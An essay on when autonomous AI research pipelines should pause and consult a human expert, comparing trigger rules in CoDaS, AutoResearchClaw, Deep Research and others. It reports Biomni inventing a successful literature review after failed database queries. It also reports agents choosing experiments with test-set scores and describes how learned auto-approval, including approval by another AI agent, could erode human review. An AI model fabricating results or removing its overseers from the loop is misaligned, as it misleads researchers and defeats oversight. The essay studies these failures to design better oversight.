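# When an autonomous AI research system should pause and ask a domain expert

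## How an autonomous research pipeline works, and how it can stop for a person

An autonomous research pipeline is a chain of AI agents and programs that proposes hypotheses, runs analyses or experiments, interprets the results and writes them up, with no person acting between the steps. An agent here means a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses its own next action and can search databases, run code or operate instruments. The idea predates language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces it to Adam, a laboratory robot of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Today's pipelines have a much broader scope, and some are very fast. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that wrote complete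 papers for about $15 each and another, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

At that pace a person cannot review every step, so someone has to decide in advance when the pipeline should stop and consult a domain expert. A domain expert is a person trained in the field under study, such as a clinician or a materials chemist, not the engineer who maintains the system.

### One cycle, step by step

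In an invented example, a hospital wants a blood marker for a kidney disease. It gives a pipeline 400 stored blood samples, half from patients with the disease and half from healthy people, with the levels of 1,000 molecules measured in each. The hospital's standard test sorts 80% of people correctly.

The run begins with the question and a decision about what would count as an answer, such as a molecule that beats the standard test. A literature agent then searches for published work and decides which papers matter and which findings to treat as established. A hypothesis agent proposes candidate molecules and decides which to try first. The next step is the analysis (in other fields, a physical experiment), which involves more technical decisions: which samples to use for fitting the statistical model, which to hold back for testing it, and how to measure success. At the interpretation step,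 the system decides whether a good score means a marker, a fluke or a mistake. Last, a writing agent decides what to claim and how strongly.

Real runs often return to earlier steps, and an agent called the orchestrator decides which step runs next. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage pipeline of the same name. After an experiment, the system proceeds if the evidence supports the hypothesis, refines the experiment if the result is weak but the direction is sound, and goes back to form new hypotheses if the approach is fundamentally flawed. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical components of such systems: a planner, a memory, a set of available actions, and a verifier that checks intermediate results for accuracy and plausibility before they enter the memory.

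The verifier alone is not enough. King calls every arrow in the research loop "a potential failure point". One of his examples is an analysis that is mathematically correct but answers the wrong question, which is what the blood-marker search is about to produce.

### Four ways to interrupt or correct a run

The analysis singles out one molecule, M, which sorts 97% of the held-back samples correctly. M is a breakdown product of a drug that doctors prescribe after diagnosing kidney disease, and nearly all the patients take it. M therefore shows who takes the drug, and would be useless for finding undiagnosed patients. The result still looks like a discovery because M sorts the samples so accurately and the literature agent finds no paper connecting it with kidney disease.

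One way to catch this is a **fixed checkpoint**, a pause at the same stage of every run, whatever the results. The pipeline might always show its plan to a kidney specialist before the analysis starts. A careful specialist could well ask whether the patients were already on treatment. But at that stage M is one name in a list of 1,000, and nothing distinguishes it from the others. AutoResearchClaw has a mode that pauses at literature screening, experiment design and final quality review.

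A **trigger** is a condition that makes the system pause during a run and ask a person. The hospital's rule might be to stop if a candidate beats the standard test by more than ten percentage points and the search finds nothing published on it. M meets both conditions, so the specialist now has one name to look at and a reason to be suspicious of it. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDaS, a system for finding health markers in data from wearable devices. CoDaS has a similar trigger, plus one for findings that contradict established knowledge and one for searches that stall. AutoResearchClaw's trigger, SmartPause, instead fires when the system's estimate of its own uncertainty passes a threshold. That might not help with M, since the system's estimated uncertainty would probably be low after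 a score of 97% on held-back samples.

An **automated gate** rejects or relabels a result without asking anyone. In the example, a gate could throw out the result if any patient has samples in both the fitting set and the held-back set. AutoResearchClaw keeps a registry of every number its experiments produced and rejects a draft if its abstract or results section contains a number that is not in the registry. CoDaS labels its candidates with terms such as "conditional", "exploratory" or "rejected". Gates take up no expert's time, but they catch only the faults that somebody foresaw and could write down as code. M passes the duplicate check. It would fail a check against a list of drug breakdown products, but someone would have to think of supplying that list.

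The remaining option is **review after the run**, when the specialist reads the finished report. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a tool for this that works on AI-written papers, reviewer feedback and scores, without intervening in the system that produced them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model judge whether automated research runs contained methodological faults. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the final paper, about the same as guessing on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and 74% of the time when also given the run's logs and code. A clinician might do better or worse than the model, but one who gets only the paper also lacks the logs and code.

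### Leakage, false alarms and misses

The problem with M is leakage, which means that information about the answer gets into the inputs and makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They sort the cases into three main types. In the first, the data for fitting and testing are not cleanly separate, which is what the duplicate check looks for. In the second, the model has an input it should not have, such as a stand-in for the outcome, and M is an example. In the third, the test data come from a different population than the one the claim is about. The hospital's samples have this problem slightly too, because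 they come from treated patients and healthy volunteers, while a screening test would have to work on people without a diagnosis.

Human researchers make the same mistakes. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed a large study that had reported links between microbes and 33 types of cancer, along with near-perfect predictors for telling the cancers apart. Most of the sequences that the study had counted as bacterial were human. A step that transformed the raw data had also created an artificial signature, even for microbes that the sequencing had not detected. More than a dozen follow-up studies were also in doubt. According to the review article *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, the study was retracted in 2024, and a second paper built on the same framework was retracted in 2025. The predictors'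 near-perfect accuracy was visible from the start, and a trigger for implausibly good performance is meant to catch that sort of result.

Triggers also produce errors, such as false alarms, which are pauses that were not needed. Suppose another candidate in the blood-marker search also beats the standard test by a wide margin, and the literature search finds nothing on it because the relevant papers use an older name. The run pauses, the specialist recognises a familiar sign of kidney damage, and the run continues as it would have without the pause.

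A miss occurs when the pipeline should pause but doesn't. Suppose only 70% of the patients take the drug. M now identifies those patients and none of the others, so it sorts about 85% of all samples correctly, five points better than the standard test. The run continues because the rule triggers a pause only when the margin is more than ten points. The report then presents M as a modest improvement, which is arguably worse than presenting it as a sensation, since modest improvements attract less scrutiny. The hospital could lower the margin to three points and catch M, but then the pipeline would also stop for many genuine small gains. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better signal, such as a record of which patients were on which drugs.

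### The cost of always asking and of never asking

A pipeline that never asks a person carries M into every later stage. Kong and colleagues warn that later stages can amplify early errors. Here, the next agent looks for a biological mechanism that links M to kidney disease, and a language model with access to the whole literature will probably come up with a plausible one. Selecting which results to report makes this worse. Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and found that both chose which experiments to report using an internal score with access to the test results. The score favoured experiments that did well on the test data even where the training or validation results were weak, so a result due to chance or data leakage is more likely to become the main finding.

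Asking at every step creates a different problem. AutoResearchClaw offers a mode in which a person approves each of its 23 stages. At FARS's pace of a paper every 2.3 hours, that would mean ten approvals an hour, day and night, too many for any specialist to read properly. The best figures on this come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Another company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those requests probably concerned harmless commands that users were right to approve, and Anthropic published it while arguing for fewer requests. Still, a clinician who has just approved forty sound steps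 will probably be less alert to an error in the next one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the useful region lies in between, with human attention going to a few decisions where domain judgment matters most.

Software designers faced this problem long before research agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for programs that share control with their users. One is that a program should consider how much a needless question would bother the user before asking it. The paper's test case, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted help scheduling a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, went ahead when it was high, and asked when it was in between. These thresholds could change with circumstances, so the program could require more certainty before acting if the user was absorbed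 in other work. LookOut's users could answer its question because they knew what they wanted, but an expert whom a research pipeline asks to interpret a result may not know what it means either.

### How autonomous the systems are in 2026

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades research systems from L0 to L4. At L0 people do everything, and at L1 AI assists them. At L2 AI carries out substantial parts of the work and people verify it. At L3 AI leads and people step in when the work becomes uncertain or falls short, and at L4 AI completes ordinary research without needing people. As of May 2026 the survey found no field with convincing evidence of robust L3.

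| Field | Level in the survey | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and formal sciences | L2, the highest position of any field | Choosing problems that matter, dropping weak directions |
| Chemistry and materials | Advanced L2, best systems near L3 | Physical synthesis, repeating results in other laboratories |
| Physics and engineering | Advanced L2 | Calibration and measurement of real apparatus |
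| Robotics | Advanced L2 | Transfer from simulation to real machines |
| Biology and biomedicine | Middle to advanced L2 | Variation between living systems and protocols |
| Earth and environment | Selective to advanced L2 | No way to experiment on the planet, long waits for confirmation |
| Medicine | Early to middle L2 | Patient safety, legal and ethical responsibility |
| Economics and social sciences | Early to middle L2 | Establishing causes, interpreting context |

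The order follows how quickly and cheaply something other than the AI can check the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) states the general rule that how much autonomy a system can have depends on the strength of the available verification signal. Code runs or fails within seconds, while checking a blood marker may take a new group of patients and several years.

These grades depend on the scale. King uses six levels, and his Level 3 requires only that a system choose and run its own experiments on a question that people have set. Several robotic laboratories seem to fit that description, though *AutoResearch AI* rates them L2 because people still verify the results. For AI research itself, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work and is not fully autonomous in any part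 of it that the company measured.

Pausing starts to matter most when a system moves from L2 to L3. At L2 a person is checking the output anyway, so a missed pause may only waste time. At L3 routine checking stops, and the system's own requests for help have to replace much of it. King wants a complete AI scientist to recognise when a problem lies outside its validated domain and to request human assistance, but this is hard to build. The open questions are which conditions should make a pipeline pause, whether pausing makes its findings more reliable or only delays them, and who decides what the result means after the expert has answered, given that the system chose the question and will write the report.

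## Three conditions for calling the expert: the CoDaS biomarker system

Kim and colleagues at Google and partner universities and hospitals published the design of CoDaS in April 2026 and have since revised it. They give only a sentence or two to each of the three triggers for calling the expert: surprisingly good results, contradictions and stalled searches. They describe the automated gates at much greater length, with numbers. Gates caught the errors that CoDaS is known to have detected.

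### The system and its data

CoDaS searches for digital biomarkers, which are measurements from a phone or wearable device that go along with a health condition. The user states a goal in plain language, such as finding signs of severe depression, and supplies the data. An orchestrator then takes the run through six phases:

1. Agents profile the data: which variables exist, how much is missing, and which outcome to predict.
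2. Literature agents list the established markers for the condition, and a hypothesis agent proposes features to test.
3. In a repeated loop, language models suggest further features, such as the ratio of night-time to daytime phone use, and conventional statistical programs test them.
4. Each surviving candidate goes through 11 statistical checks. A Critic agent looks for reasons to discard it, and a Defender agent argues for keeping it.
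5. Agents search the literature again, this time only for the survivors, and propose a biological mechanism for each.
6. Writing agents draft a report for a human expert to review.

Kim and colleagues ran the system separately on three cohorts.

| Cohort | Participants | Data | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Wellbeing (DWB) | 7,497 US adults | Sleep, steps, heart rate and phone use over about four weeks | PHQ-8, an eight-question depression score |
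| GLOBEM | 497 university students, some in more than one year (704 observations) | Phone and fitness-tracker records, with over half the values missing | PHQ-4, a four-question mental health score |
| WEAR-ME | 1,078 US adults | Heart rate, steps and sleep, plus fasting blood tests | HOMA-IR, an index of insulin resistance |

That makes 9,279 participant-observations from 9,072 people.

Most of the associations that CoDaS found are weak. The best sign of depression in DWB was how much a person's sleep duration varied, with a Spearman correlation of 0.252. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of the same people on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.) A model based on demographic data explained 18.8% of the variation in depression scores, and adding CoDaS's leading features raised that to 22.8%. The first trigger is based on the idea that a very strong result would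 stand out among such weak ones.

### A result that is too good and has no precedent

A candidate biomarker has what Kim and colleagues call a plausibility gap if it predicts the outcome better than expected and has no clear counterpart in the literature the system retrieved. The orchestrator then pauses the run and asks a medical professional to help interpret the candidate.

One of the two quantities the system needs to apply this rule is the candidate's predictive strength relative to an expected strength. The statistical programs already calculate the predictive strength, but Kim and colleagues don't say where the expected strength comes from. Other results in the same cohort would be a reasonable source. In DWB, the leading candidates have correlations between about 0.15 and 0.25, so a phone-use feature at 0.5 would be very surprising. In WEAR-ME, where routine blood measures such as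 HDL cholesterol reach about 0.4, it would be much less so. A single cut-off for all datasets would therefore work badly in at least one of them.

The system also has to measure how closely the candidate matches earlier work. CoDaS already rates each candidate's originality by its conceptual distance from the established markers it listed at the start. That rating seems like the natural input for the trigger, though the published design doesn't connect the two. The outcome can depend on how close a match has to be. One of the WEAR-ME candidates is a "cardiovascular fitness index", a person's step count divided by their resting heart rate. Its correlation with insulin resistance is −0.374. Researchers have long linked fitness to insulin resistance, but this way of measuring it from a wearable is new. The run continues if the general link counts as a counterpart, but if only earlier work on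 the same ratio counts, the candidate meets half of the condition.

A faulty literature search could also make the trigger unreliable. An expert who reviewed reports from several AI systems complained that one, Biomni, had invented a successful literature review after its database requests failed. In CoDaS, a search that returned nothing without reporting an error would make every strong candidate look unprecedented and cause false alarms. Invented references would make a fluke appear to have a precedent and cause missed alarms.

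The wording of the question also matters. Asking an expert to interpret a result tends to imply that the result is real, but a result this surprising is more likely than an ordinary one to be a mistake. In the hypothetical blood-marker search, a kidney specialist who is asked "What mechanism could link M to the disease?" may well think of one. The specialist is more likely to mention the drug if asked "Why else might these patients have M in their blood?"

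### A result that contradicts the literature

The conflicting-evidence trigger fires when a substantial finding fundamentally contradicts what the literature agents have identified as established. To detect this, the system must turn published work into claims it can compare with data, such as "people with depression take fewer steps", match each finding to the right claim, and decide whether a difference in direction or size amounts to a contradiction. Kim and colleagues don't specify what the orchestrator should ask the clinician in this case, but presumably it should ask whether to believe the data or the literature.

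The WEAR-ME results contain a conflict of roughly this kind. CoDaS found that several standard blood-count measures rise with insulin resistance, including the white-cell count (correlation 0.332). The team that originally collected the data had reported no significant differences in the standard blood-count measures between insulin-resistant and insulin-sensitive participants. In a note beneath a table, Kim and colleagues suggest that a correlation across all 1,078 people has more statistical power than a comparison of groups, and they advise caution until the finding is confirmed on held-out data. The white-cell count still passed all 11 checks and received CoDaS's highest label, "screened". None of those checks compares a candidate with published findings, although the Critic is supposed to look for inconsistencies with the literature.

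It isn't clear that the trigger should fire here, because one earlier analysis is hardly an established paradigm, and a trigger that fired at every disagreement with a single paper would fire constantly. The two analyses also used largely the same people, so the disagreement is about statistical method. A statistician might settle it faster than a clinician, but CoDaS has no rule for choosing between kinds of expert.

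### A search that has stalled

The stagnation trigger fires when successive rounds of search fail to beat a preset performance baseline. The system has to record the best score from each round, compare it with the baseline and count the failures. It then asks the expert to propose a new transformation of the data, which is a much more concrete request than asking for an interpretation. A sleep specialist might suggest comparing bedtimes on working days with bedtimes at weekends.

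Two other mechanisms affect when the search loop ends. A module called GapChecker decides whether to refine the features further or move on, based on how much the predictions are improving, how novel the candidates are and how many pass validation. CoDaS also has a convergence rule based on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two rounds each produce 20 candidates and 18 of them are the same, the similarity is 18/22, or about 0.82. Kim and colleagues don't give the cut-off or specify exactly which sets the rule compares. Presumably the loop stops when a round returns nearly the same candidates as the round before. The DWB run had four rounds, and the search converged at round 3.

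Small gains and a stable list of candidates can mean that the system has found everything there is to find, or that it is stuck looking in the wrong place. Comparing the scores with a baseline helps to tell these apart, so the order of the checks matters. If GapChecker or the convergence rule acts before the stagnation trigger, a stuck search goes straight to validation without anyone consulting the expert. The number of failures required also matters, because in a run of four rounds, a trigger that waited for three failures would leave one round to try the expert's idea. The published design doesn't specify the order of the checks or the number of failures.

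One would most expect this trigger to fire on GLOBEM. A model using all the validated features reached an AUC of only 0.535. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen student with signs of depression above a randomly chosen student without them, so 0.5 is guessing. A simpler type of model reached 0.588 with demographic facts alone and 0.694 when it also had five of CoDaS's features. So the search either failed to beat the demographic baseline or beat it comfortably, depending on the model.

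Kim and colleagues do not report any question to an expert about GLOBEM. They consider the near-chance score consistent with a conservative pipeline working on sparse, noisy data. The Data Science Agent, another Google system, scored 0.523 on the same cohort, which suggests that the data were the main problem. If so, a clinician's idea for a better feature would probably have helped little. The trigger is based on the assumption that a stalled search needs new features, but the search may instead need new data, or it may be better to give up.

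### Gates with thresholds, triggers without

The latest version of the paper gives no numerical threshold for any of the three triggers. For many of the automated gates it does.

| Condition | Threshold | What CoDaS does |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility gap | None given | Pauses and asks for interpretation |
| Conflicting evidence | None given | Pauses and asks for expert input |
| Stagnation | None given | Pauses and asks for a new feature |
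| Candidate correlates with an excluded variable | Above 0.85 | Removes the candidate |
| Candidate has an implausibly strong correlation | Above 0.85 (samples over 30) | Rejects the candidate |
| Share of the applicable checks that a candidate passes | 70% or more, including four core checks | Labels it "screened" |
| Same, for weaker candidates | 40% to 70% | Labels it "conditional" |
| Best model predicts at or near chance | AUC below 0.55, or R² below 0 | Leaves the model results out of the report |

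An excluded variable is the outcome itself or a direct clinical stand-in for it, which CoDaS is not supposed to use as a predictor.

When a threshold is published, other people can check whether a result depends on it. Kim and colleagues chose 0.85 because biomedical researchers conventionally treat it as the boundary of a very strong association. They report that no candidate had a correlation between 0.80 and 0.90 with an excluded variable, so a slightly different cut-off would have changed nothing. No thresholds are published for the triggers, so nobody can run the same check on them or estimate how many false alarms and misses they would produce. The triggers may have no numerical thresholds, and the orchestrator, which relies on a language model, may instead judge each case from a written instruction.

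The gates also handle some of the cases that the plausibility-gap trigger might be expected to catch. Suppose that the laboratory records molecule M only as present or absent. In the original example, where M sorts 97% of samples correctly, its correlation with the diagnosis is about 0.94, and CoDaS would reject it as implausibly strong without needing a clinician to look at it. In the version where only 70% of patients take the drug, the correlation is about 0.73 and M passes that gate. The trigger is useful mainly for results of this second kind, which are surprisingly strong but not strong enough for automatic rejection. The same gate would also reject a genuine, nearly perfect marker, even though a second opinion would be most valuable for that sort of result.

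Some checks are also less strict than they seem. One of the 11 requires only that a candidate's correlation have the same sign as the midpoint of its confidence interval, the range of values that the data support. A human reviewer later found a reported value outside its own interval, an obvious error that a check on signs alone would allow.

### The squared-glucose feature

The best-documented case of a result that was too good comes from the WEAR-ME cohort. The outcome there, HOMA-IR, is fasting glucose multiplied by fasting insulin, divided by a constant. Someone with glucose of 100 mg/dL and insulin of 12 µU/mL scores 100 × 12 / 405, or about 3. Google Research lists both glucose and insulin among the participants' blood tests, so the dataset contained the two values needed to calculate HOMA-IR.

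CoDaS has a rule against this, which removes fasting glucose from the possible predictors when the system loads the data. Even so, a candidate called glucose_sq, the square of the glucose level, appeared among the features. Kim and colleagues don't explain how it got there. Presumably the rule removed the original column and an agent then built a new one.

The feature passed 10 of the 11 checks, well above the 70% pass rate that a candidate needs for the best label. Most of the checks test whether an association is due to chance, a few unusual people, one subgroup or the choice of statistical method. The association between squared glucose and HOMA-IR exists because glucose is part of the HOMA-IR formula, so it will appear in any sample, survive any reshuffling test and hold for both men and women. Leakage of this kind produces unusually stable results, so more stability tests would not have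 helped.

The check that works here compares each candidate with the excluded variables. Suppose three people have glucose levels of 80, 95 and 120. Their squares, 6,400, 9,025 and 14,400, are in the same order. Spearman's correlation uses only the order, so the correlation between glucose and its square is 1, above the limit of 0.85. The Critic agent, which runs this comparison, rejected the feature without human involvement because it was not independent of the outcome.

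To see what such features could do, Kim and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. With both the Critic–Defender debate and the overlap comparison switched off, the cross-validated R² on WEAR-ME rose from the full system's 0.389 to 0.963. The model appeared to explain 96% of the variation in insulin resistance among people whose data it had not used for fitting. Squared glucose could hardly have produced this result alone, since HOMA-IR also depends on insulin, and Kim and colleagues attribute the figure to "such features" in the plural.

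The CoDaS paper presents the case as evidence for the debate between agents, but its results better support the overlap comparison. Removing only the debate raised R² from 0.389 to 0.407 and left it unchanged on DWB. R² jumped to 0.963 only when the overlap comparison was disabled too. That comparison, a simple correlation test with a fixed limit, may have provided most of the protection.

A clinician would almost certainly have caught the problem from the feature's name. One expert reviewer spotted the same kind of error in a report by the Data Science Agent, which had presented triglycerides as the top predictor of metabolic syndrome, a condition that doctors diagnose partly from triglycerides. But the plausibility-gap trigger probably wouldn't have sent glucose_sq to a clinician, because it requires a result to be both too good and unfamiliar. The feature did perform better than expected,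 but it had many counterparts in the literature, since the link between glucose and insulin resistance is among the most studied in medicine. Many other leaks also involve very familiar variables.

The overlap comparison can also miss problems, because it depends on somebody having put the right variable on the excluded list. Glucose was an obvious variable to exclude, but the drug behind molecule M would not have been. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their subgroup checks cannot rule out medication use as a hidden cause.

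Another WEAR-ME rejection is harder to judge. The ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol had a correlation above 0.5 with HOMA-IR and, like squared glucose, passed 10 of 11 checks, but it is not part of the HOMA-IR formula. CoDaS rejected it because doctors already use it as an index of metabolic risk and can get it from routine blood tests, so it adds little. Yet the system kept the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL, which is also familiar and available from routine tests. Whether a marker adds anything useful in the clinic is a medical question that a physician could have answered in a minute or two.

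### What the expert is allowed to see

When CoDaS consults an expert, it limits what they may comment on and what they may look at. Kim and colleagues call this the human review boundary. Feedback may cover biological mechanisms, plausibility and general analytical guidance, such as suggesting a transformation when the search stalls. During feedback sessions, the expert has no access to raw data, measures of model performance or fold-level predictions (the model's predictions for each group of people left out of the fitting).

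This restriction is meant to prevent another form of leakage. If a clinician could see that one sleep feature predicted depression well in the held-out group and another did not, she might innocently recommend more features like the successful one. The held-out group would then have influenced the choice of features, so a good score on it would no longer be independent evidence. The drawback is that when the system consults an expert about a suspiciously good result, the expert cannot see how good it is.

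### What the evaluation left out

Kim and colleagues provide no evidence that the triggers improve anything, and it isn't clear that any of them fired. They report no count of pauses, no example of a question that the orchestrator put to a clinician, and no answer that changed a run. They also write that CoDaS worked "without human involvement during the discovery phase" and that human review came only afterwards, which would mean that the stagnation trigger never helped a stalled search.

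The timings for the DWB run also indicate that the system did not spend time waiting for a clinician to reply. The computing phases took 8.8, 307.5, 89.5, 17.4 and 73.3 minutes, for a total of 496.5 minutes, and the whole run took 8.28 hours, or about 497 minutes.

The ablation study doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't test human feedback. Kim and colleagues removed the agents' debate, the repeated search loop, the literature search, the agent that profiles the data, a reinvestigation step and the validation procedure, one at a time. Some of these mattered a good deal. Without the profiling agent, for example, R² on DWB fell from 0.228 to 0.120. Adding human feedback to the same table might not have told us much, because the table measures predictive performance, which goes down when an expert gets a leaking feature removed. A useful test would have to count wrong claims in the final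 reports, with and without the pauses.

*An AI tool for prioritizing candidate biomarkers from wearable sensor data* (Kim, 2026) is a shorter account for a wider audience. It renames the system the Biomarker Discovery Framework and describes the human role as supervision and review of the finished draft. It does not mention the three triggers.

Kim and colleagues did have people test the quality of the finished reports. Fifteen experts assessed reports by CoDaS, Biomni, the Data Science Agent and Google's AI co-scientist without knowing which system had written each one. CoDaS had an average score of 3.74 out of 5, and the others scored between 1.63 and 2.12. In 21 assessments of CoDaS reports, the experts recommended acceptance in two, minor revisions in eight, major revisions in eight and rejection in three. On average they would have kept 57% of the text. A separate panel of 12 clinicians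 rated the candidate markers. The report scores are good evidence that CoDaS writes better reports than those three systems, but they cover only finished reports. One reviewer wanted "human evaluation at intermediate stages to enable collaboration", which is more or less what the triggers are for.

If a pipeline pauses to ask a single expert whether a result is plausible, the answer may depend quite heavily on which expert it asks. In the comparison, the experts mostly agreed on which systems were better, but much less on the scores themselves. Kim and colleagues measured agreement on the scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For biological plausibility it was 0.37, the second lowest of the seven qualities the experts rated and below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Some of the disagreement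 may come from differences among the experts, whose backgrounds ranged from medicine to machine learning and whose research experience ranged from none to 19 years. A panel of specialists in one disease might agree more.

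## Trigger rules in other research systems

CoDaS pauses when a result is too good, contradictory or stalled. Other research systems mostly use more general signals, such as the system's own uncertainty or a language model's assessment of the last round of work. These signals transfer more easily between fields, but Deep Research, AutoResearchClaw and MatHarness all lack an explicit trigger for a result that is better than it should be.

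### Deep Research: a decision after every cycle

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents Deep Research, an interactive system for biomedical questions. In each cycle, which usually takes minutes, the system searches the literature, analyses data, updates a working hypothesis and plans the next tasks. In semi-autonomous mode, a "continue research" agent then decides whether to start another cycle or wait for the user, and it should pause if any of seven conditions holds. The examples here come from the invented search for a kidney-disease marker.

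| Condition | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Findings that affect the core hypothesis exclude each other | One paper reports that a molecule protects the kidney, another that it does harm |
| Ambiguous intent | The question has several readings, or the findings lead away from the user's goal | "Marker" could mean one for diagnosis or one for tracking treatment |
| Forked paths | The possible next steps are incompatible | Concentrate on early disease, or include all stages |
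| Convergence | The hypothesis is stable and well supported, and more work adds little | The same molecule comes first in three cycles |
| Low marginal value | The research has answered the question sufficiently | A molecule clearly beats the standard test |
| Interpretive disagreement | The same evidence supports rival conclusions | A high level could reflect the disease or its treatment |
| Unrequested complex analysis | The plan includes heavy computing that the user did not ask for | Training a new model on all 1,000 molecules |

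If none of these applies, the system continues as long as it has a clear next step and each cycle adds enough new information.

According to the software's documentation, BioAgents' *Deep Research*, the agent receives the completed tasks, the current hypothesis, the proposed next steps, the number of cycles so far and the mode. It returns a yes-or-no decision on whether to continue, a confidence from 0 to 100, an explanation and the reason for the decision. The published code uses only the yes-or-no decision, so a decision to continue has the same effect at a confidence of 51 as at 99, and users who want more pauses have no confidence threshold to adjust.

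The system also limits the number of cycles. In semi-autonomous mode, it asks for feedback after 5 cycles by default, even if no trigger condition has been met. In autonomous mode, it runs for up to 20 cycles and ends earlier only if the planning agent has no further tasks to propose. BioAgents' *Deep Research Mode* describes the 20-cycle limit as a hard cap and the 5-cycle limit as adjustable. A third mode, steering, stops after every cycle.

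Molecule M, the drug breakdown product that looked like a marker, would probably make this system pause, but for the wrong reason. After a few cycles, the hypothesis that M indicates kidney disease would look stable and well supported, which meets the convergence condition. The system would then present M to the user as an answer rather than a problem. The interpretive disagreement condition fits M better, but it can trigger a pause only if one of the agents has already considered the drug as an explanation.

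The message to the user might not help much either. BioAgents lists the message's contents as the current objective, findings, insights, discoveries, next steps and a request for feedback. The list omits the reason for the pause, although the agent has just produced one. The system also asks whoever started the run, who may not be a domain expert.

Nobody has shown that the seven conditions make the system pause at the right moments. Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the data analysis agent, so their results don't test the pause rule. The agent answered 48.8% of open questions correctly on a set of computational biology problems.

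### SmartPause: a threshold that moves with past approvals

SmartPause, AutoResearchClaw's uncertainty trigger, uses a numerical threshold at every stage instead of a list of conditions. Liu and colleagues call the threshold "learned" because it depends on the researcher's past responses. The system pauses more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrides it and continues without pausing at stages where the researcher nearly always approves.

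Liu and colleagues give no formula for the uncertainty or for how the threshold moves. AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide* is more specific and names four inputs:

- a quality score for the stage's output, which comes either from simple rules or from a "PRM" (probably a process reward model, which grades intermediate steps);
- the importance of the stage, with lower thresholds for hypotheses and experiment design;
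- how often the researcher has rejected output from that stage;
- the AI's confidence.

The guide doesn't give the weights or explain how the system measures confidence, so anyone rebuilding SmartPause would have to choose both. The choice of confidence measure matters because a language model that rates its own answer may give high confidence to a mistake that would show up if the system generated five answers and compared them.

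When the system pauses, the researcher sees a summary of the stage's output and can approve, reject or edit it, discuss it with the AI, add guidance, go back to an earlier stage, or stop the run. By default, the system waits 24 hours for a reply. By the guide's estimate, a run takes 30 to 60 minutes of a person's time and two to four hours of computing.

EurekaClaw's *Gate Mode and Human Review* describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and asks its reviewer a narrow question. The screen marks each step of the proof as verified or low confidence, and anyone who rejects the proof has to name the step with the most serious gap. The system then tries once more, using that criticism. But pressing Enter approves the proof, so approval is the easiest response.

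Easy approvals are a particular problem for SmartPause because it learns from them. According to its guide, the system adapts after five or more runs, and future runs will automatically approve stages that a researcher always approves. The approval history doesn't distinguish between a researcher who checked the output and found it sound and one who was busy and pressed a key. So when a researcher approves without reading, the system learns to pause less often, and output with unnoticed errors counts as evidence that the stage is safe.

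The process is also hard to reverse. Suppose the code-generation stage leaks test data into the model in one run out of ten. A researcher who never reads the code will approve it five times out of five, and from then on the stage runs without a pause. The researcher then has no chance to reject anything, so the rejection rate stays at zero however many leaks follow. Only another input, such as a low quality score, could bring the pause back, and a leak is unlikely to lower that score if it makes the results look better.

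Five runs are too few to rule out an uncommon fault, even if the researcher catches every leak. A stage that leaks in 10% of runs has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of producing five clean runs in a row. If five approvals switch off the pause, the system will more often than not stop asking about that stage.

AutoResearchClaw's co-pilot mode, which includes SmartPause, requires approval of the literature screen, the experiment design, the decision to proceed or change direction, and the final quality check. These pauses would limit the damage if the learning cannot override them. But the software lets another AI agent approve stages on the researcher's behalf. If those approvals also adjust the threshold, a model that approves too readily could gradually remove the human from the process.

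AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns of a related problem with standing approvals for AI agents. A person who approves a whole pattern of operations in advance makes one judgment when granting approval, rather than judging each operation as it happens. AWS suggests keeping such approvals narrow and revocable, and either ruling them out for riskier operations or asking for confirmation again at set intervals. These safeguards matter more for SmartPause than for ordinary standing approvals, because the researcher may never have decided to grant one. A simple remedy would be to pause a small, random share of the runs that would otherwise go through. The system could also count only approvals given after the researcher opened the full output, which the interface already has a separate command for.

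Liu and colleagues tested SmartPause only in combination with six fixed pauses, in one of their experiment's seven modes of human involvement. The human responses were scripted, so there was no real reviewer who could grow tired or careless, and the experiment could not have revealed the feedback problem.

One unattended run shows a signal that SmartPause could use. The system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model, and all eight gave identical results, with zero error and zero variance. A programmed check issued a warning, but the fully automatic mode never pauses, so the warning did not reach anyone. The run continued and produced a paper whose results could not answer the research question. Such a warning is a better reason to call someone than a vague sense of uncertainty, because it identifies what looks wrong.

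### MatHarness: an auditor that can escalate
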